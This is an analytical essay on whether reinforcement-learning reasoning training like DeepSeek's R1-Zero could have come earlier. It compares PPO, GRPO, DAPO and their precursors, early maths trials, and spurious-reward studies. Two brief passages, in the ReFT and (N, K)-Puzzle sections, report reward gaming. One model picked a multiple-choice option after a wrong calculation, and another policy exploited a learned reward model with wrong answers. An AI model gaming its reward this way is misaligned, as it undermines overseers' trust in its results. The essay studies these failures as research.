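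Wang and colleagues proposed limits that widen as an action's probability falls, so that each stays within a fixed KL divergence. If this divergence is set to give an action with probability 0.5 the usual upper limit of 1.2, their equation gives an action with probability 0.01 an upper limit of about 4.5, which lets that probability rise to 0.045 in one batch. DAPO's limit, published six years later, lets it rise only to 0.0128. DAPO's version is simpler because every token has the same limits, but the problem it addresses was already known.

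### PPO on language models

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied these methods to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used PPO to train the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a requested style and to summarize articles. The reward was a reward model's score minus a KL penalty, and the reward model was trained on people's comparisons of sample texts.

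A year later, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the trained models' summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written. By September 2020, at least one laboratory had software that could run PPO on a language model with billions of parameters. R1-Zero's training step has the same outline, but uses a program that checks answers instead of a learned reward.

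### Precursors of GRPO and DAPO

A few other parts of GRPO and its later refinements also have precursors outside language. OpenAI's public PPO code from 2017 divided advantages by their standard deviation over a batch. In a March 2020 blog post, John Schulman described the formula that GRPO uses to estimate the KL divergence. Carlos Florensa and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on goals they reached some of the time, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard. Fabio Pardo and colleagues (2017) warned that a learner should not treat running out of time as a real end to the task. Reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to steer behavior, goes back to the 1990s.

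| Part | Nearest precursor | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GRPO** | | | |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | REINFORCE | 1992 | Nothing |
| Ratios and clipping | PPO | 2017 | Nothing |
| No critic for text generation | Rennie and colleagues | 2016 | Use on a large language model |
| Group mean as baseline | Leave-one-out baseline, minimum risk training | 2014, 2016 | Very little |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Division over the whole batch | 2017 | A separate division for each prompt |
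| KL penalty | Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Its place in the loss instead of the reward |
| **DAPO** | | | |
| Looser upper clipping limit | Wang and colleagues | 2019 | One fixed limit for all tokens |
| Dynamic sampling | Florensa and colleagues | 2017 | Refilling the batch after discarding uniform groups |
| Equal token weights | PPO's published formula | 2017 | Nothing, apart from correcting common code |
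| Ignoring answers cut off at the limit | Pardo and colleagues | 2017 | Dropping the whole answer |
| Gradual length penalty | Reward shaping | 1990s | The particular formula |
| No KL penalty | Ordinary PPO | 2017 | Nothing |

Researchers in 2020 could have worked out the mathematics in every row. Only one part of GRPO's scoring rule, the separate division for each prompt, lacks a close match in earlier work, and it made little difference in later experiments.

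But a table like this makes the choice look easier than it would have been, because it starts from methods that succeeded. Someone in 2020 would have seen the same techniques among hundreds of others with similar claims. Pan's count of recent methods and their rare adoption shows that the problem persists.

### The defaults of a careful team

A team starting in 2020 would most likely have copied the settings used by Ziegler and Stiennon, which were PPO with a critic, λ at 0.95, a KL penalty and several updates per batch. Batches held a few hundred to about a thousand answers, comparable to R1-Zero's 512 per update, but each prompt normally got only one answer. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, give 1 to 20 samples as the usual range in their field. Outputs were also very short, at 24 tokens for Ziegler's continuations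 and at most 48 for Stiennon's summaries.

At those lengths, the usual λ was a sensible choice. This is the weight that the final reward keeps in the first token's advantage:

| Length of output | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 9% | 31% | 79% | 100% |
| 48 tokens | 0.7% | 9% | 62% | 100% |
| 200 tokens | under 0.001% | 0.004% | 14% | 100% |
| 2,000 tokens | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 100% |

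The default λ became harmful only when answers got longer, so people training summarizers had little reason to question it. A team working with 200-token solutions could have found the problem by trying 0.99, which would probably have improved results and suggested trying 1. A team that started with answers of several thousand tokens might have tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, seen similar failures with all three, and concluded that λ was not the cause.

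The best general advice available would have made reasoning training worse. For *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google trained more than 250,000 agents, varying over 50 design choices, and recommended a λ of 0.9. Their agents controlled simulated robots, which earn rewards throughout an attempt. In reasoning training, the only reward comes at the end, and the study gave no guidance on how to adjust for that.

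In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, a more useful study from 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, came from code details that the PPO paper barely discussed, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. With those details in place, PPO did about as well without clipping. These experiments also used simulated robots, but the general lesson carries over. A careful reader would have known that a failed PPO run is weak evidence about policy gradients in general, and that the settings deserve a systematic search.

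To estimate how large a search the team would have needed, suppose it doubted four defaults and tried three values of λ (0.95, 0.99 and 1), three strengths of the KL penalty (usual, weak and none), one or sixteen answers per prompt, and a short or long limit on answer length. Changing one default at a time takes only seven runs, including the original, but could miss a combination that works. For example, a longer limit may not help while λ is still 0.95, and λ = 1 matters less while answers are short. Trying every combination takes 36 runs. Dropping the critic, as captioning researchers had done, removes λ and reduces this to 12.

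The smaller *Tulu 3* run took 520 GPU-hours, so 36 runs of that size would take about 19,000. That is less than a fifth of the figure Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The runs would have taken several times as many GPU-hours in 2020, when GPUs were slower, but a large laboratory could have run them. The estimate assumes that the model solves enough problems for the runs to show which settings work better. If it solves almost none, all 36 runs will fail alike.

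### The dispute over machine translation

A team considering such a search would also have looked at reinforcement learning on text, where results in translation were mixed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) called the training unstable but reported the best result so far on a Chinese-English benchmark. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) described gains in isolated experiments that were hard to repeat on stronger systems. In one case from 2016, scores improved on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, but people who judged the results found no improvement.

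Choshen and colleagues made the most damaging criticism. They trained a German-English translation system with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, so something else, called the peakiness effect, must have caused the improvement. With no baseline, every sampled word becomes more probable, and the model most often samples the words it already rates most probable. These updates cancel on average, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but a model that takes a limited number of random steps still tends to become more certain. More certainty can improve a translation slightly even if the model has learned nothing new. The effect closely resembles what later papers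 on reasoning training call entropy collapse.

They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The best word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were initially most probable earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 updates, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. When the real model's most probable word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning helps only when the pretrained model is already nearly correct.

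Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiments had left out standard techniques and had tested a case with little to gain. They used reinforcement learning on a collection of talks with two starting models. One had already trained on that collection, and the other had trained on different text. These are the BLEU scores:

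| Training | Model trained on the same collection | Model trained on different text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitating the human translations | not run | 29.38 |

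The constant reward improved neither model. The informative reward added at most about half a point for the model that knew the material, but several points for the other. For the second model, a baseline nearly doubled the gain, and the method that compared five translations of each sentence did best. That method also had five times as many samples to learn from, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing translations.

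This is good evidence that policy gradients on text could learn from a reward. It also explains much of the earlier disappointment, because we would expect only small gains from a model with little left to learn. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all these methods would fail from a random starting point, since the model would never produce an output with a reward above zero. Choshen and colleagues were still largely right that results depend on what the pretrained model can already do.

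Translation was also unlikely to show large gains. Imitating the human translations beat every form of reinforcement learning in the table, so anyone who had such translations could train on them instead. Kiegeland and Kreutzer thought the potential of reinforcement learning lay in tasks with a reward but no reference text to imitate. A mathematics problem with a known answer and no written solution fits that description, though they were thinking of people's preferences between translations. Until their reply appeared in June 2021, a well-informed team could reasonably expect little from reinforcement learning on text.

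### Components and the knowledge of how to combine them

John Schulman thought that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. He said this in a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a company that makes programming software, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He also mentioned nanoGPT, a small program by one person that trains a GPT-style model on a single machine.

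Schulman's remark is about chat models and does not mention reasoning. GPT-3.5 answered without long reasoning, and its training relied on imitation and human preferences. Even if Schulman is right, that does not show that a small team could have trained a reasoning model by 2019. TeamDay's claim that the barrier was knowledge and conviction rather than computing power is the website's interpretation.

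The assumption of full hindsight matters a great deal here, because a person with hindsight knows which published ideas to use, which to ignore, and that the effort will succeed. For reasoning training, such a person in 2020 would have set λ to 1 or dropped the critic, sampled many answers to each problem, allowed long answers and weakened the KL penalty. Existing methods made all of this possible. But the published advice was to use a lower λ, language-model researchers kept answers short and penalized drift from the original model, and the best-known study of policy gradients in translation suggested that the reward hardly mattered.

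That kind of ignorance can delay a field, but it differs from lacking an algorithm, because a new algorithm may require an insight nobody has had. A team can find a good combination of known parts by running a few dozen experiments, if its model is strong enough for the good combinations to stand out.

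## Earlier trials of the same algorithms on weaker models

Several teams trained language models on mathematics with GRPO or PPO in the months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek had GRPO in February 2024, but the first gains from it were modest and similar to those from PPO. If the algorithm had been the obstacle, results should have jumped with GRPO while PPO kept failing.

### GRPO's first results

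Shao and colleagues started from a code model with 7 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages, then trained it to imitate worked solutions, and used GRPO last. The scores rose at every stage:

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Code model | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After mathematical pretraining | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After imitating worked solutions | 82.9% | 46.8% |
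| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO added about 5 points on each benchmark, while the extra pretraining had added 35 points on one and 24 on the other. GRPO also raised the score on a Chinese school benchmark from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the training problems were in English.

The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the team made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The update rule was essentially the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero eleven months later, but almost everything around it was different:

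| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion, of which each token uses 37 billion |
| Starting point | Model trained on worked solutions | Base model |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Exact checks |
| Problems | Similar to GSM8K and MATH | Up to olympiad level, plus programming and logic |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.04 | 0.001 |

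Both runs used GRPO, so GRPO can't explain why the second did so much better. The first run's limit of 1,024 tokens left no room for the long reasoning, with self-checks and restarts, that R1-Zero developed. Exact checking of answers was a separate change, which *DeepSeek-R1* credits to Junxiao Song, who had also proposed GRPO.

Shao and colleagues also examined how GRPO had changed their model by sampling many answers to each problem. The most common answer was right more often than before, but the share of problems with at least one right answer did not increase. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They thought this might be partly because they had trained it on familiar questions and used ordinary sampling.

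### PPO in early 2024

Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, described their work at ByteDance as the first attempt to use reinforcement learning to fine-tune large language models for mathematics problems. Their models first imitated solutions written by GPT-3.5, either in words or as short Python programs. PPO then used the same questions, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 for no number. These are the GSM8K scores:

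| Model | Form of solution | Imitation only | Brief imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 6.7B | Words | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7B | Python | 58.8% | 68.9% |
| Code Llama, 7B | Words | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Code Llama, 7B | Python | 63.7% | 75.3% |
| CodeGen, 350M | Python | 20.4% | 28.4% |
| Galactica, 125M | Python | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| CodeParrot-small | Python | 13.8% | 16.8% |

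PPO improved every model, including ones about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The settings discounted the final reward as steeply as the usual λ of 0.95 does, but the solutions were short enough that this made little difference.

The trials ran into two problems. Without a KL penalty, Code Llama's accuracy fell to zero, and on multiple-choice questions, a model could easily earn the reward by luck. In one example, the model calculated the area of a rhombus as 172 instead of 198. Its answer was not among the options, but it chose 198 anyway and got full reward. When Galactica wrote its solutions in words, it scored 58.1% on the multiple-choice benchmark with or without PPO. When the team removed the options and asked for a number, PPO raised its score from 40.1% to 45.2%.

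Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with expert iteration, which, like RAFT, trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. They used Llama 2 models, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. On GSM8K, the models scored:

| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with two examples in the prompt | 5% | 3% |
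| PPO | 32% | 41% |
| Expert iteration | 31% | 40% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 41% | 48% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 44% | 51% |
| Imitation, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% |

The starting scores in the second and third rows are suspiciously low, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Part of the very large gains in those rows probably came from just learning to answer in the expected form. PPO added only 3 points to a model already trained to imitate worked solutions.

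In March 2024, six months before OpenAI announced o1, Havrilla and colleagues reported that progress stopped early in training. PPO reached its best scores after at most about 60,000 answers, and a KL penalty was critical to prevent a collapse after a hundred or so updates. Because all the methods produced similar results, they blamed limited exploration rather than the algorithm. They argued that the models hardly explored beyond what they had learned from pretraining and worked solutions, and that progress would depend on new ways of encouraging exploration.

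*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO on the much smaller problem of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The model used GPT-2's architecture, with 124 million parameters, but was not pretrained on ordinary text. It learned arithmetic from 200,000 examples and the puzzle from 300,000 more. It then solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the kinds it had trained on, and 8.8% of puzzles that paired a target with a count of numbers it had not seen together.

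Their PPO set λ to 1 and had no KL penalty. With an exact reward, both scores improved throughout a run of 2.56 million answers. With a learned reward model, they rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below their starting values, because the policy had found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. In a separate run with nothing to restrain the policy, performance quickly dropped to zero.

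This trial used PPO with an exact reward, λ = 1 and no KL penalty, which is close to what Open-Reasoner-Zero used a year later to match DeepSeek's results. It worked on a network with a 2019 design. But the solutions were three lines of arithmetic, and the model had not been trained on examples of checking or abandoning an attempt, so PPO had no such behavior to reinforce.

### What the early trials can isolate

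The early trials differed from the successful 2025 runs in model, reward, problems, answer length and amount of training, and the effects of only some of these differences can be separated.

Zhang and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same starting model, so their experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can ruin a long training run. But exact rewards were not enough for a breakthrough. Luong and colleagues used them and gained 3 to 12 points on GSM8K. Havrilla and colleagues tried both kinds of reward. In models first trained to imitate worked solutions, the learned reward did slightly better than the exact one at 7B (46% against 44%) and equally well at 13B.

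The amount of training is also an unlikely explanation on its own. Luong and colleagues made 300 passes through about 7,400 GSM8K questions. At one answer per question in each pass, that is 2.2 million answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Havrilla and colleagues used far fewer, but their models had already stopped improving.

None of the trials isolates the effect of answer length or problem difficulty. A grade-school problem takes only a few steps, so a model gains little by writing a longer solution and checking it. Checking helps more on hard problems, but a weak model solves so few of them that most prompts give no training signal, as the formula for uniform groups showed. Other possible causes of the delay also changed over the same period, including the cost of compute, the software for generating long answers, and the interest in reward models that grade each step.

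The model is the difference with the best evidence, because DeepSeek and others later changed it while keeping the training much the same.

### DeepSeek's attempts with smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes early experiments with two smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Reinforcement learning repeatedly failed to improve their AIME scores meaningfully. As the answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason more accurately. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek advises other researchers to use a sufficiently large model when testing reinforcement learning without prior imitation.

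Size can't be the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, for about 10,000 updates:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | not run |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (ordinary version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's training | 22.3% | 18.1% |

This model was no larger than the one that had failed, but it specialized in mathematics. In DeepSeek's comparison of PPO with GRPO, a 16B mixture-of-experts model also improved on MATH, which is easier than the AIME. Success seems to depend on how often the starting model can solve the training problems, and increasing its size is only one way to raise that rate.

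DeepSeek chose a model released before o1 because its own base model might have learned from the output of OpenAI's models. It had trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, on web pages and e-books collected up to 2024. It did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written reasoning, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

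The Qwen2-Math experiment makes it unlikely that reasoning training depends on copying o1. It doesn't rule out help from earlier chatbots' step-by-step answers, which were already common online by August 2024. A team in 2020 would have had neither source, only textbooks, forums and worked solutions by people, which usually leave out the false starts.

### Identical training, different models

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), by Gandhi and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that such text matters. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a number puzzle, and Qwen improved far more. The models have the same number of parameters, but Qwen already tended to verify its results and to backtrack when an approach failed.

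To test whether these habits were the cause, they first trained Llama on examples that contained them. They then did the same with a broader set of text from a public collection of mathematical web pages, adjusted so that the habits appeared more often. After this training, the same reinforcement learning algorithm improved Llama about as much as Qwen, so the difference had come from the models' earlier training data.

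This makes the base model less of a barrier than it first appears. A team with an unsuitable model could have prepared it by selecting or writing the right text, as Kim and colleagues did with conversations. But the team would have needed to know which habits to look for, whereas Gandhi and colleagues could see them in a model that was already improving.

### Gains from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study known as "Spurious Rewards", in which another team trained several models with rewards assigned at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse with random rewards.

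Like the constant reward in the translation experiments, random rewards should have no effect on average. *Checking the Checkers* lists three explanations for why the Qwen model improved anyway:

- Clipping prevents the random pushes from cancelling exactly, which strengthens habits the model already has. For this model, one such habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy.
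- The model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers.
- Stronger models lose less from random rewards, so they are more likely to come out ahead. Supporters of this view argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

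Some of the gain may also be a measurement artefact. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that using the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so the starting score probably understates what the model could do. The instruction-tuned version gained little.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how sensitive the effect is to pretraining. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main pretraining stage (3.9 trillion tokens) and one from early in mid-training, after 5 billion more tokens (an extra 0.13%). Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed.

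These results weaken some of the evidence from earlier sections. Many algorithm comparisons used Qwen models and older benchmarks such as MATH-500, where a method could appear to work without learning much from the reward. The risk is smaller on newer tests such as the 2025 AIME, where the gains from random rewards largely disappeared. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model scored 36% on that test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that *Reasoning or Memorization?* found stable gains on a clean benchmark only with correct rewards.

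### Does training add ability or select it?

All this fits the argument of Yue and colleagues that training does not extend the range of problems a model can solve. They compared base models with their trained versions over many attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and overtook them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The share of problems with at least one correct answer is then:

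| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem. Shao and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in 2024, when GRPO did not change the share of problems the model solved at least once.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in individual tokens. They took answers from a base model and, at each position, checked whether its trained version would have preferred a different next token:

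| Base model | Training | Positions where the preferred token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.3% |

Almost all the newly preferred tokens were already among the base model's top five, and on average they ranked about second. The changes came where the base model was unsure how to continue. Akgül and colleagues say that RLOO has the same effect, though their table covers only GRPO and PPO. If all three algorithms make the same kind of small change, no single one of them is likely to have been essential.

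To test cause and effect, the team replaced the base model's token with the trained model's choice at every position where the two disagreed, and the base model then matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match was almost guaranteed, because both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer. The small number of corrections needed is more informative. In a second test, the team corrected tokens wherever the base model was very uncertain, without checking for disagreement, and recovered all of the accuracy gain for one pair of models and much of it for others.

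The team also built a method without a reinforcement learning loop. It samples a few hundred answers from the base model once, then adjusts the model's predictions only where it is uncertain, favouring tokens that led to correct answers. They report that it matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning at about a thousandth of the cost. The comparison covers only mathematics. Many of the models are from the Qwen family, so the doubts about contaminated benchmarks also apply here.

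Yue and colleagues' conclusion has met several objections. One is that a model given hundreds of attempts can get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The rhombus example in *ReFT* shows how bad reasoning can be marked correct.

Early results from weak starting points also look less like pure selection. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiment, PPO raised the share of GSM8K problems that the 13B model solved at least once in 96 attempts from 27% to 83%. Imitating worked solutions had about the same effect (84%), so they concluded that PPO was not discovering anything new. But PPO still left the model able to solve many more problems than before, even allowing for some improvement in formatting.

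More recent work suggests that the choice of problems matters. Akgül and colleagues cite controlled experiments from 2025 in which reinforcement learning produced real gains on problems that were difficult for the model but still within its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on an ordered series of problems can take a model beyond what its base version can do.

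The two sides may be closer than they seem, because many small selections can add up to a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It solves 25% of two-step problems but only 0.1% of ten-step ones. If it practises on two-step problems until each step is 95% reliable, it will solve 60% of the ten-step problems, provided the steps are of the same kind. Training has only made correct steps that the base model could already produce more likely, but for practical purposes the model has gained a new ability.

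### What this means for a GPT-3-class model

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, is the natural test case for whether reasoning training could have started earlier. Havrilla and colleagues list GSM8K scores for versions trained on worked solutions. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, solved 31% of the problems on the first attempt. A version with about 7 billion parameters solved 20% on the first attempt and 71% at least once in 96 attempts.

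If training only selects among answers a model can already produce, these figures leave a lot of room for improvement on grade-school problems, and at a pass rate near 30% almost every prompt would have given a training signal. A gain of 3 to 12 points, like those in *ReFT*, would have raised the largest model to between 34% and 43%. By this crude extrapolation, the result would probably have been worth publishing but well short of o1.

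Training GPT-3 with one of these algorithms would also have had a strong competitor. Sampling many answers from the largest GPT-3 and using a trained checker to choose among them raised its score from 31% to 55%, so a team comparing the two approaches in 2021 could reasonably have preferred the checker. On competition problems, which GPT-3 would rarely have solved, an algorithm that selects correct answers would have had few to choose from.

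If training can build abilities step by step, the prospects are better. A team could have started with two-step problems and moved to harder ones as the pass rate rose. Such problems are easy to generate for arithmetic and logic puzzles, but much harder for mathematics in general. Before this training, the team could also have given the model examples of checking and backtracking, as the work of Gandhi and colleagues suggests. Even then, GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, so it could not have written answers as long as R1-Zero's without changes to the model itself.

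On either view, replacing PPO with GRPO would have made little difference to GPT-3. PPO already worked on short answers, and pass rates on hard problems would have been just as low with GRPO.

The closest experiments used either older models or a modern recipe, but not both. Luong and colleagues used PPO and exact rewards to train older and smaller models, including Galactica, which Meta released in 2022. But they used short answers and mostly easy problems, and the worked solutions came from GPT-3.5, which did not exist in 2020. DeepSeek used a modern recipe on Qwen2-Math-7B, but that model came out only a month before o1. A direct test would apply the modern recipe, with many answers per problem and problems of increasing difficulty, to a model from around 2020. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so outside researchers would need an open model of similar age and ability.
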